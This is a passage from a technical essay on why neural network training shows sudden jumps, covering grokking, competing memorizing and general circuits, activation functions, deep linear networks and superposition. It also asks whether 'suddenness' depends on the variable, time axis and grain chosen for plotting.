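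Whether the preferred solution itself jumps at the critical size depends on κ. For a given total logit on the training data, the preferred mixture minimizes P_G²·w_G^(2/κ) + P_M²·w_M^(2/κ). If P_G stays at 2 while more data raises P_M from 1.8 to 2.2, the general circuit's share of the total logit rises from 45% to 55% with κ = 1. With κ = 4, the share jumps from zero to 100%, because any mixture gives a larger sum than using only the circuit with the smaller P. Answers to new inputs flip in both cases, since the two circuits favour different answers there and the network gives the answer with the larger logit.

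The theory predicts that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs until it answered every one correctly, then continued training on only a subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. They saw similar reversals on many other arithmetic and reordering tasks.

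Although accuracy fell sharply, the balance between the circuits changed steadily. At a fixed total weight norm, the ratio of the general circuit's logit to the memorizing circuit's rose continuously over six orders of magnitude as the subset grew. This resembles the κ = 1 case, in which a mixture shifts smoothly and the answer depends on which part is larger. The researchers also trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs to look for ones that settle at an intermediate accuracy. At least six clearly did, and many others stayed there for up to millions of epochs before they generalized fully.

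The critical size depends on the circuits a network already has. Networks that began with the general circuit reached about 70% accuracy after further training on a smaller set of 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

A change of preferred state explains ungrokking better than it explains the jump in an ordinary grokking run. In such a run, the dataset is above the critical size from the first step, so the general circuit is more efficient throughout. It develops more slowly than the memorizing circuit but catches up during training. In one run that Varma and colleagues followed, the network had fitted the training data by step 200. The general circuit's logit for the right answer passed the memorizing circuit's by about step 1,500. The loss on new pairs began to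 fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000.

The general circuit overtook the memorizing circuit 2,000 steps before performance on new inputs improved, which seems to contradict the simple example, where the two events coincide. One reason for the gap is that the researchers could not isolate the memorizing circuit directly. They counted everything the general algorithm did not explain as memorization, which tends to overstate the general circuit's strength. They also compared logits for right answers, whereas a memorizing circuit hurts performance on new inputs by raising the logits of wrong answers.

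Weight decay is essential to this account, but grokking can occur without it. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a model that groks without weight decay or any similar penalty, and without the rounding errors that some researchers suspect contribute to grokking. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits. They also leave open why general circuits are slower to learn.

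### A small subnetwork that takes over

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found that the memorizing and general parts of a network can be largely separate sets of units, rather than abstract components of its logits. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 examples. The input was 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of three of them. The network had to learn which three from the examples. After each stage of training, they deleted as many units as they could without changing the network's predictions, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, and counted the units left.

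When accuracy on new inputs jumped, the number of units needed fell by orders of magnitude. In five runs, the final subnetwork had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units. Giving each combination of three values its own unit takes eight units, and the researchers also constructed a working solution with six. The final subnetwork came to match the full network's predictions as accuracy jumped, while the remaining units became worse at reproducing them.

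During the plateau, the average weight norm of these units resembled that of a random group of the same size until slightly before the jump. It then rose rapidly while the norms of the other units decayed. This looks much more like a circuit forming close to the jump than like the long formation phase in modular addition. But the norm measures only the size of a unit's weights, and small weights could already have been turning towards the three relevant inputs. Merrill and colleagues note that earlier work had found measures of progress before grokking.

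The dense part of a network may do more than memorize, so the competition in a real network can involve a partial rule as well as memorized answers. On modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that accuracy on new pairs was above chance before grokking, at about the level a network would reach by recognizing that a + b equals b + a. They found almost no early generalization on division, where order matters.

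### Grokking without a second circuit

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, obtained delayed generalization from a model that has no competing circuits. The model multiplies each input number by one weight and adds up the results. Its task is to match the outputs of another model of the same kind, and it counts as correct on an input if its squared error is below a cut-off ε. For normally distributed inputs, accuracy depends only on the average squared error L:

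accuracy = erf(√(ε/2L)),

where erf is a standard S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Accuracy is 10% when L is 63 times the cut-off, 68% when L equals the cut-off and 90% when L is 0.37 times the cut-off.

Training and test accuracy rise at different times because a limited sample varies more in some directions than in others. Errors in a direction where the training inputs hardly vary add little to the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly. New inputs vary equally in every direction, and the same errors hurt more there. Late in training, the loss on new data is 1/(1 − √λ)² times the training loss, where λ is the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. At λ = 0.9 the ratio is about 380. Both losses then fall at the same rate, but the loss on new data reaches the cut-off much later. For a strict cut-off, the delay is

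ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²),

where η is the learning rate, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Nothing in particular happens to the model when accuracy rises. Levi and colleagues call the apparent transition an artifact of how one defines accuracy, and they found similar behaviour in some two-layer networks.

Because of this control, we can't infer from a grokking curve alone that a network has gained a new understanding of the task, or even that it has formed a second circuit. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) adds examples from other linear models and from Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions to data. The control does not explain grokking on modular addition, however. The linear model's loss on new data falls smoothly from the beginning, whereas the loss in Nanda and colleagues' network stayed high for more than 9,000 epochs and then dropped,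 so the cut-off in the accuracy score cannot explain the delay.

The linear model also produces a delay more readily than a sudden rise. With the settings from one of Levi and colleagues' experiments (λ = 0.9, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001), training accuracy in the model reaches 90% by about step 1,900. Accuracy on new data reaches 10% near step 800 but doesn't reach 90% until about step 20,500. This rise can look much more sudden on a logarithmic time axis than on an ordinary one.

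### When one circuit removes the other's training signal

In the grokking examples, the general circuit had time to overtake the memorizing one, but it may never do so if the network memorizes quickly enough. Nguyen and Reddy studied this possibility with their task of finding the context item that matches a target and copying its label. They drew all the training contexts from a fixed set of K labeled items, so the network could either look up the label in the context or memorize all K labels.

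In their simplified model, an attention head does the copying and a separate block of units does the memorizing, and the network adds the two logits. The head has a matching score β and a copying strength w, which early in training obey

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)·w·e^β,

where N is the number of items in the context and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor c₁ is the average probability that the memorizing block still gives to the wrong label. It starts at one half. When the block gives the right label 90% of the probability on every item, c₁ is 0.1 and the head learns five times more slowly. At 99% it learns 50 times more slowly. The memorizing block does not interfere with the head's computation, but it removes the loss from which the head would have learned.

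The head forms only if it can do so before this signal runs out. Suppose, for illustration, that c₁ shrinks exponentially, as ½e^(−t/1000). A head that would take 500 units of time without any memorization then takes 693. One that would take 900 takes about 2,300, and one that would take 990 takes about 4,600. A head that would take 1,000 or more never forms. Near this limit, small differences in starting weights therefore determine whether the network learns the general solution.

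Nguyen and Reddy measured how long the memorizing block takes for different datasets and found that the time grows as K^0.7. This implies a threshold of about 10,000 items when N is 100, and the threshold should grow as N^1.43. In a trained transformer, it grew as N^1.41. Of the roughly 250 networks they trained near the threshold, most either acquired the head fairly early or did not acquire it. The network had enough capacity to memorize every dataset in the range they measured, so a lack of capacity did not cause it to generalize.

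The head's growth here is self-reinforcing, since w and β speed each other up, so the circuit itself surges when accuracy jumps. But whether the head surges depends on the memorizing block. After the head forms, the memorizing block keeps learning, but very slowly, because the head has removed most of the loss. If weight decay acts more strongly on the head than on the memorizing block, the head weakens as memorization continues, and the network gradually stops using the context.

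### Four strategies and two kinds of change

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced a task with more than two possible solutions. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a fixed set of Markov chains. A Markov chain chooses each symbol according to probabilities that depend on the symbol before it.

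A network can predict the next symbol in four ways. Two of them use counts from the sequence itself and also work on new chains. After A B C A B A, a network that counts single symbols would favour A, which makes up half the sequence, while one that counts pairs would predict B, which has followed A both times. The other two rely on memorized training chains. The network works out which chain produced the sequence, from the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs, and uses that chain's stored probabilities.

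A weighted average of the four strategies' predictions matched the transformer's predictions almost perfectly. During training, the weights in this average shifted, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly, even where the training loss was smooth. Because these weights describe only the output, they don't show whether a strategy gained weight because its circuit had just formed or because a rival circuit had weakened.

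Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits behind the four strategies. All their networks began by counting symbols. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to memorize, while those trained on more switched to counting pairs, using a form of induction head. Of 64 runs at 94 chains with different random starts, some formed the pair-counting circuit early and the others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. The second attention layer's symbol matching also peaked at either a high or a low value in these runs, with few values between.

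Gibson and colleagues explain the split with a gate that combines two circuits' predictions,

p = ϑ·p_a + (1 − ϑ)·p_b,

where p_a and p_b are the probabilities that circuits a and b give to the symbol that comes next. Training raises ϑ when circuit a predicts better, and lowers it when b does. The gradient that reaches circuit a contains the factor ϑ, and the gradient that reaches b contains 1 − ϑ. At ϑ = 0.9, a therefore has nine times b's factor. If the gate learns faster than the circuits, a small early advantage can grow into a decisive one, even for a circuit that would be worse once both had finished learning.

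They tested this by changing how quickly the network learned each solution. In one experiment, they weakened the gradient that teaches the first layer to attend to the previous symbol, without altering what the network computes from given weights. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the general solution. In another, they fed the identity of the chain directly into the second layer's units, which made memorizing faster and raised the number of chains needed about tenfold. The first experiment is especially strong evidence for a race because it changed neither the network's capacity nor the final loss of either solution. Park and colleagues' results also support a race. A transformer four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it counted pairs, which they attribute to faster memorization in the larger model.

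The two changes from single symbols to pairs happened differently. Networks that generalized switched abruptly from counting symbols to counting pairs. To explain this, Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to a few trained numbers. The two most important control attention to the previous symbol and the matching of symbols. On the plateau, changing either number barely affects the loss, but slight statistical regularities in the data push both upward. For instance, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it produced two steps before. When the researchers removed this regularity, the attention number grew as the square of time instead of in proportion to it. Once both numbers are large enough, the softmax makes the loss fall steeply. The main parts of the general circuit were still growing when the loss dropped, so the jump happened because the circuit was forming.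 In modular addition, by contrast, the general circuit was already complete but masked by a stronger one.

Networks that memorized changed gradually from recognizing chains by single symbols to recognizing them by pairs. In these networks, the second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages what the first layer has written about each pair. Later units use that average to look up the chain's probabilities. During training, the averages for different chains became easier to separate, and the information they carried about which chain was present rose towards its maximum. A network can therefore use them a little better at each stage. The first layer's attention to the previous symbol rose sharply in these networks too, even though their predictions shifted gradually from one strategy to the other.

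A circuit that forms first can later be replaced. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, memorizing the chains by pairs gives a lower training loss than the general solution of counting pairs, and networks that had learned to count pairs eventually drifted back to memorization. Memorization had the lower loss both before and after the abrupt improvement, so the improvement came from the general circuit forming first, not from a change in the preferred solution. The drift back took longer as the number of chains approached 7,000. Above that number, Gibson and colleagues expect the general solution to last, because the network can no longer store and retrieve the chains reliably.

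## Nonlinear activations and growth through several layers

Much of the memorizing in these networks happens in hidden units, each of which has a threshold. A unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total z through an activation function. Activation functions let a stack of layers compute things that a single layer can't, but their flat stretches can slow training. Most of the suddenness in such networks, however, comes from multiplying weights across layers, and it remains even without an activation function.

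### Three shapes of threshold

The ReLU, a common activation function, outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose z starts at −2 and rises by 0.001 per training step. The output stays at 0 for 2,000 steps and then climbs in a straight line, reaching 1 at step 3,000. The curve has a sharp bend at step 2,000 but no jump. Averaging over many texts smooths out the bend, because z differs from text to text. If z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 0.01 when the mean of z is −2, 0.08 when it is −1 and 0.40 when it is 0.

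The GELU, which many language models use, is a smoother version of the ReLU. It multiplies z by the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Sigmoid units, common in older networks, output 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which levels off at both ends.

| Input z | ReLU output | ReLU slope | GELU output | GELU slope | Sigmoid output | Sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.0005 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
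| −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.085 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.083 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.954 | 1.085 | 0.881 | 0.105 |

The gradient on a unit's weights contains the activation's slope as a factor, so a ReLU unit that is off for an example gets no gradient from it, however much turning the unit on would reduce the loss. The steady climb from −2 must therefore have some other cause. Earlier layers may change the unit's inputs, or gradients from examples for which the unit is already on may move its weights.

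Suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −0.5, no bias, and two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). On the first input, z is 0.5 and the unit is on. On the second, z is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the unit is off. If training on the first input raises the first weight to 0.7, z on the second becomes 0.02 and the unit switches on there too. If the second input were instead (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first, z on it would stay at −0.5 no matter how long the unit trained on the first input.

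A GELU unit always gets some gradient, but that gradient may push it away from activating. GELU reaches its minimum, about −0.17, at z ≈ −0.75, and its slope is negative below that point. If a larger output would lower the loss, gradient descent therefore makes z even more negative for a unit at z = −2.

If a sigmoid unit has a bias of −ln N and its other inputs add up to s, its output is e^s/(e^s + N). This is also the attention weight of a token with score s among N others. Like training through softmax, training through a sigmoid can therefore produce a long delay followed by rapid growth.

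### Dormant neurons and staircase losses

In a two-layer network, each neuron has incoming weights w and an outgoing weight a, and the network adds up a·ReLU(w·x) over all its neurons. When all the weights start close to zero, the loss often falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) describes how this begins. While the neurons are still tiny, the proportions between their weights change until they point in a useful direction, and this happens before they grow.

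Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, developed this picture into a way of calculating which neuron grows next and when. They separate active neurons from dormant ones, whose weights are too small to affect the output. On a plateau, the active neurons have settled and leave a residual, the part of the right answers that the network doesn't yet produce. A dormant neuron's utility U is the average over the data of the residual times the output that the neuron would have if its weights had a norm of 1. Each dormant neuron turns towards higher utility, while its norm m grows (with a learning rate of 1) as

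dm/dt = κ·U·m^(κ−1).

The constant κ is 2 for a ReLU neuron, whose output scales with both a and w, and 3 for a neuron that squares its input before multiplying by a. Kunin and colleagues count a neuron as active when its norm reaches 1. This happens when κU, added up over time, reaches

−ln m₀ if κ = 2, or (m₀^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ > 2,

where m₀ is the starting norm. For κ = 2, a neuron that starts at 0.001 needs an accumulated utility of 6.9, and one that starts at 0.01 needs 4.6. For κ = 3, they need 999 and 99.

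A less useful neuron can activate first if it starts larger. With κ = 2, a neuron with a utility of 0.5 that starts at 0.001 activates at time 6.9, while a neuron with a utility of 0.4 that starts at 0.01 activates at 4.6/0.8, or about 5.8.

A dormant neuron's growth is self-reinforcing, and its output begins to matter roughly when its norm m reaches 1, though nothing in the neuron switches at that value. With constant utility and κ = 2, the logarithm of the norm rises linearly throughout the plateau. The neuron's contribution to the output is proportional to m², so if m starts at 0.001, the contribution starts at a millionth of its value at m = 1 and reaches a thousandth of that value halfway through the plateau. Once the norm reaches 1, the active neurons quickly readjust together, the loss drops, and the smaller residual gives every remaining dormant neuron a new utility.

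Kunin and colleagues tested this on modular addition with 20 numbers, using a network of squaring neurons. They encoded each number as a pattern of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in that order, and a numerical version of the theory closely matched the training run. The maximum utility is proportional to the cube of a wave's strength, so, other things equal, a wave half as strong takes about eight times as long to appear. However, the proof that the method agrees exactly with training covers only a simple linear model, and Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that real loss curves are not always visibly stepwise.

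Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, proved that the staircase appears in two-layer ReLU networks when all the training inputs are perpendicular to one another. They measure time in units of ln(1/α), where α is the scale of the starting weights, and take α towards zero. In the same units, the logarithm of a dormant neuron's norm has to rise by 1. Its rate of growth depends on the examples that activate the neuron and that the network hasn't fitted yet. If there are k of these among n training examples, and every target is 1, the rate is √k/n.

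Suppose there are four examples. Neuron A is on for examples 1, 2 and 3, neuron B is on for 3 and 4, and both have positive outgoing weights. A grows at a rate of √3/4 = 0.433 and activates at time 2.31. It then fits its three examples almost at once, and the loss, half the average squared error, drops from 0.5 to 0.125. By then B is 82% of the way to activating. Only example 4 still has an error, so B's growth rate falls from 0.354 to 0.25. B activates at time 3.04, when the loss drops to zero.

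On a logarithmic scale, B grew mostly during the first plateau, although on the loss curve it seems to form during the short second one. If the weights started at a millionth, B's norm would be about 0.08 when A activated, and B would supply less than 1% of the right answer to example 4. In a test with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times Town and colleagues' method had predicted.

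The ReLU affects which examples the network learns together. On perpendicular data, a neuron that is off for an example stays off for it, so its starting weights determine which examples it can help to fit. A neuron can fit a given example only if it starts on for that example and its outgoing weight has the right sign, which has a one in four chance. With 64 examples and 30 neurons, the chance that some example has no suitable neuron is at most about 1%. Each step is sudden, however, because of the growth law, in which a and w speed each other up.

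Plateaus can also occur after neurons have become large. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), two neurons turn to point in the same direction and grow together towards a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The neurons are identical at this saddle and separate only once training has moved away from it.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) applies the activation method to a generalized form of Chughtai and colleagues' reordering task, in which networks must combine a longer sequence of operations. The solution again consists of matrices of different sizes, and the theory predicts that two-layer networks with polynomial activations learn them one at a time. If the data encode all the matrices equally strongly, an n-by-n matrix has a utility proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2) for sequences of k operations,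 with a further reduction for matrices that need complex numbers. A four-by-four matrix therefore has half the utility of a single number when k is 2, and an eighth when k is 4.

Chughtai and colleagues' network learned its two kinds of matrix in the same order. But a factor of two is far too small to explain why the larger kind appeared about 200 times as late. Their network also had to generalize from part of the data, while the theory assumes training on every possible sequence.

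### How depth lengthens the first plateau

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long the first plateau lasts in deeper networks with smooth activations such as GELU and tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. What matters is the number r of layers that start with small weights, rather than the total depth. In a simplified chain with one weight per layer, each small weight v initially grows as

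dv/dt = v^(r−1),

in units of time that depend on how strongly the inputs predict the output. Growing from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 0.09 units with one small layer, 2.3 with two, 90 with three and 4,950 with four.

During this wait every z stays close to zero, where a smooth activation is almost a straight line, so the first jump comes before the activation's curvature has much effect. Rawal and DeWeese also found no staircase in a network with a single output, where all the features that make up the target begin to grow together, in proportions fixed in advance. Their theory requires that a linear function of the inputs can at least partly predict the target. This excludes tasks such as predicting the product of two hidden values, where neither value alone predicts the answer.

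*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) points out that earlier theories of repeated plateaus in deep nonlinear networks all relied on treating the networks as equivalent to linear ones. Results about linear networks are therefore relevant to explaining plateaus in nonlinear ones.

### Jumps without an activation function

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for networks with several layers and no activation functions. A network of this kind can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently. The training data contain modes, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs with some strength s. In a network with two weight matrices, its own strength for a mode is a product, a = pq, where p is the weight into the hidden layer and q the weight out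 of it. Gradient descent changes p at the rate q(s − pq) and q at the rate p(s − pq). If p and q start equal,

da/dt = 2a(s − a),

and the solution from a starting strength a₀ is

a = s·e^(2st)/(e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀).

For s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, this becomes e^(2t)/(e^(2t) + 999). The strength passes 10% at t = 2.35, 50% at t = 3.45 and 90% at t = 4.55. With x = 2t, the formula is e^x/(e^x + 999), which is also the attention weight of a token whose score x rises steadily among 999 others with a score of 0. The linear network has no softmax or competing tokens, and its 999 comes from the small starting strength. Nobody could therefore tell from the curve alone whether a threshold or a product of weights had produced it.

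With two weight matrices the curve is fairly gentle, but more matrices make it sharper. With L of them, and equal starting weights in each, the equation is

da/dt = L·a^(2−2/L)·(s − a).

| Weight matrices L | Time until a reaches 10% | Time from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.35 | 2.20 | 48% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 30.8 | 1.0 | 3% |

All three rows start from a strength of 0.001 and have s = 1. The row for three matrices uses the same calculation as Singh and colleagues' product of three numbers. As L grows, the rate approaches a multiple of a²(1 − a). For a weight w trained through softmax, the rate was a multiple of w²(1 − w)², which is almost the same while the weight is small. So a deep linear network can also reproduce the long wait and sudden burst of a head learning where to attend.

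Several modes produce a staircase if the starting weights are small enough. For example, a network with two weight matrices might learn two modes with strengths of 1 and 0.5. If both start at a strength of 0.001, the first goes from 10% to 90% of its final value between t = 2.35 and 4.55, and the second does so between 4.0 and 8.4, so the two rises overlap. If both start at a millionth, the first rises between 5.8 and 8.0 and the second between 10.9 and 15.3, and the loss has a plateau between them. Smaller starting weights delay both rises without changing how long either takes.

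In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that their formula was a good approximation for small random starting weights, even though the exact solution doesn't strictly hold for them. They also trained a network with tanh units on the same task. Its modes rose in much the same way, although they cautioned that this probably depends on the task. Some tasks require a nonlinear network. Marchetti and colleagues, for instance, prove that no linear network can combine a sequence of operations. In such cases, the activation function makes the solution possible, but the plateau before the network learns it may still come from the multiplication of weights.

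### Sudden rearrangements of stored features

In the examples so far, a new component mostly grows alongside the old ones. The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, can instead rearrange what it has already learned. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a version that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct all six. Each input has five zeros and one number between 0 and 1.

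The network gives each of the six features an arrow in a plane. When feature i has the value x, the output for feature j is

ReLU(x·(arrow i · arrow j) + bias j),

where the dot means multiplying the arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose four arrows of length 1 point in perpendicular directions, with biases of zero, and the first feature has the value 0.8. The output for that feature is 0.8, and the outputs for its two neighbours are 0. The opposite arrow gives −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0. The network can therefore reproduce four features perfectly in two dimensions, while ignoring the other two.

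Five arrows interfere with each other because neighbours are only 72 degrees apart. The best arrangement has arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28. A feature with a value of 0.8 then produces 0.81 at its own output and 0.06 at each neighbour's. The average squared error, summed over the six outputs, is 0.111 for four arrows, 0.069 for five and 0.048 for six.

Chen and colleagues trained such networks from starting points near a four-arrow arrangement, chosen to make the transitions easier to observe. The loss settled on plateaus that matched known arrangements and dropped suddenly between them. In one sequence, the network went from four arrows to five, then improved its constant guess for the feature it still ignored. Adding a fifth arrow shrinks the angles between neighboring arrows from 90 to 72 degrees, which changes how the network represents features it had already learned. This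 is closer to internal reorganization than to the growth of a single dormant neuron, even though each training step still moves the arrows only slightly.

They also calculated which arrangement is most probable for a given amount of data, weighing how well each fits the data against a measure of its complexity. By this calculation, six arrows should replace five as the most probable arrangement at about 600 examples, and random sampling of possible weights showed the change between 600 and 700. The training runs used 1,000 examples, enough to make six arrows more probable, but Chen and colleagues never saw a run move from five to six.

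The polygons depend on the ReLU. Without it, the −0.8 from an opposite arrow would count as an error, and the network could at best keep two directions and lose the rest. Even with well-chosen biases, its error could not fall below 0.18. Chen and colleagues note that when some features matter more than others, the problem without the ReLU amounts to finding the data's principal components, the directions that account for most of its variation. Learning those also involves a series of saddles with lower and lower loss, so stepwise progress does not depend on the ReLU.

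The ReLU makes some plateaus completely flat in certain directions. In the plain five-arrow arrangement, the output for the ignored feature is zero for every input, and its bias can take any negative value without changing the loss. The gradient in these directions is therefore zero, whereas in a linear network a mode with a small positive strength always has a small gradient.

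## How the level of description changes the verdict

The same training run can look gradual in one plot and sudden in another, as when a steadily rising attention score produces an S-shaped attention weight. Some of the disagreement about sudden improvements therefore comes from what people choose to plot. A sceptic can go further and argue that whether the network changed suddenly, or whether anything new formed inside it, depends entirely on how we choose to describe it.

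### The argument that suddenness is relative

The sceptic's argument goes like this:

1. Training moves the weights in small steps, so the weights never jump.
2. A jump can therefore appear only in a summary of the weights, such as accuracy, an attention weight or the strength of a circuit.
3. Different summaries of the same run disagree about whether there was a jump.
4. No summary has a better claim than the others to settle the matter.
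5. A change is therefore sudden, or new, only relative to a summary.

A summary here consists of a variable, a time axis, a grain (how finely one divides the network and the run) and the size of the system under study. Together, these choices make up the level of description.

Ordinary training takes small steps, but the steps need not be equal. In Reddy's equations, the classifier's weight grows about eight times as fast at its fastest as at the start, so even a trained weight can grow in a burst. The sceptic can answer that distance between weights is just one more summary of the network. A ReLU unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes the same function as a unit with an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 10. Doubling the output by changing the incoming weight takes a change of 1 in the first unit but only 0.1 in the second. *You're Measuring Model Complexity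 Wrong*, a forum post on how to compare networks, makes the general point that very different weights can compute the same function, and very similar weights can compute functions that differ in kind.

The raw weights are not a neutral record, and summaries that disagree are easy to find. The argument holds only if no summary is better than the others.

### The variable

If an attention score rises steadily, plotting ln(w/(1−w)) instead of the attention weight w gives a straight line. When the score is trained through the softmax, plotting 1/w removes the resulting burst, but plotting ln(w/(1−w)) does not. In the one-score model, 1/w falls at the rate k(1−w)², which is close to k while w is small. A head that spreads its attention evenly over m tokens gives each a weight of 1/m, so 1/w is roughly the number of tokens the head is dividing its attention among.

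| Time kt | Score s | Weight w | 1/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% | 1,001 |
| 250 | 0.29 | 0.13% | 752 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.20% | 502 |
| 750 | 1.38 | 0.39% | 254 |
| 1,000 | 4.66 | 9.6% | 10 |

The last column falls in nearly a straight line from the start. If we extend the line from the first three rows alone, it reaches zero at about kt = 1,004, close to kt = 1,014, where the weight passes one half.

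A variable like this exists for any quantity that only rises, because relabeling each value with the time at which it occurred gives a new variable that rises in a straight line. Finding a smooth variable after the fact is therefore no evidence that a change was gradual. To count as evidence, the variable must also make the change smooth on runs that weren't used to construct it. Within the one-score model, 1/w passes this test, because the rate k(1−w)² is the same function of w regardless of the number of competing tokens or the starting score.

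The choice of variable can also help to identify the law of growth. If the score rose steadily, it would follow a straight line, while 1/w would fall quickly at first and then level off. The shape of the curve doesn't identify the mechanism, since a deep linear network with two weight matrices can follow the same curve as a head with a steadily rising score. But it does rule out some explanations, so the variables are not all equally informative.

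### The time axis

Researchers often plot grokking on a logarithmic time axis, where each tenfold increase in training takes up the same width. A change that lasts 1,000 steps fills 30% of a tenfold interval if it starts at step 1,000, but only 4% if it starts at step 10,000. Late changes therefore look narrower than early changes of the same length. The three phases that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition take up very different shares of the plot on different axes:

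| Phase | Ordinary axis, 0 to 14,000 epochs | Logarithmic axis from epoch 1 | Logarithmic axis from epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 10% | 76% | 53% |
| Circuit formation | 57% | 20% | 39% |
| Cleanup | 33% | 4% | 8% |

On the logarithmic axes, the loss on new data appears to fall abruptly at the end of a long run. On the linear axis, the cleanup phase that contains this drop takes up a third of the plot, but it would take up less than 12% if the axis ran to 40,000 epochs.

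This problem came up in the comments on mathematician Liam Carroll's introduction to singular learning theory, a theory of models in which many weight settings compute the same function. In the fourth post, on phase transitions, he described them as discontinuous changes. A reader objected that the word suggests something fast, while the "sudden" changes in grokking often take up most of the training time. Carroll replied that the network is definitely in two different phases before and after grokking. He guessed that during the long period in between, a large network goes through many phase transitions, reaching simpler and simpler solutions that are equally accurate.

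His reply distinguishes two meanings of "sudden": happening quickly, and jumping from one state to another as a variable such as temperature changes. A pan of water can take many minutes to boil away, yet boiling is a first-order transition because the most stable state of water jumps from liquid to gas as the temperature passes 100°C. Likewise, a network could move slowly between two sharply distinct solutions.

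However, the theory Carroll was explaining describes which solutions are most probable for a given amount of data, and he calls its relation to gradient descent an open question. Daniel Murfet, another mathematician who works on the theory, distinguishes phase transitions of this Bayesian kind from dynamical ones, which happen during training, and thinks researchers have no agreed formal definition of the dynamical kind. So it is hard to say what would make Carroll's two phases, or his many smaller transitions, an accurate or inaccurate description of a single training run.

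Some facts don't depend on the time axis. Stretching or compressing time leaves the order of events unchanged, so in modular addition the restricted loss starts to fall before the loss on new data, whichever time axis is used. Plotting one quantity against another removes time altogether. For example, accuracy plotted against the general circuit's logit shows a steep step however long the logit took to rise. The steepness of a readout is therefore a firmer finding than the speed of a change, which depends on the time axis.

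For claims about growth, the number of training steps is a better measure of time than its logarithm. The next update depends on the current weights and the current batch, not on how many steps came before, as long as the learning rate is constant and the optimizer keeps no memory of earlier gradients. A circuit that doubles every 100 steps follows the same rule throughout, but on a logarithmic time axis its doublings would seem to come faster and faster. If the learning rate changes during the run, the sum of the learning rates so far is a better measure of time than the step count.

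### The grain

A coarse description can hide whether the underlying parts change gradually or suddenly. Singh and colleagues, for example, explained the sudden formation of an induction head as the interaction of three smoothly evolving subcircuits. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the loss averages 1,000 equally important skills, and the network learns each one in a single step at a random point in a 10,000-step run. On average, it learns one skill every ten steps, and each lowers the loss by 0.1% of the total improvement. The loss appears to fall in a straight line, although the network learned every skill suddenly.

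*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* calls such changes hidden transitions. It predicts, but does not show, that they are common in large models.

A finer description of training can reveal more transitions. Olsson and colleagues had described one bump in the loss, during which induction heads formed. Jesse Hoogland directs Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to training. He and his colleagues found two transitions within that bump. In the first, previous-token heads started to form, the loss barely changed and an estimate of the network's complexity fell. In the second, the rest of the circuit formed, the loss fell and the estimate rose. Hoogland said that they didn't yet understand in what sense the network became simpler during the first transition.

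Dividing the bump more finely split one sudden transition into two, rather than showing a gradual change. The sceptic is right that the whole induction head circuit and its first part formed at different times, but this doesn't guarantee that a finer description will always favour the gradual reading.

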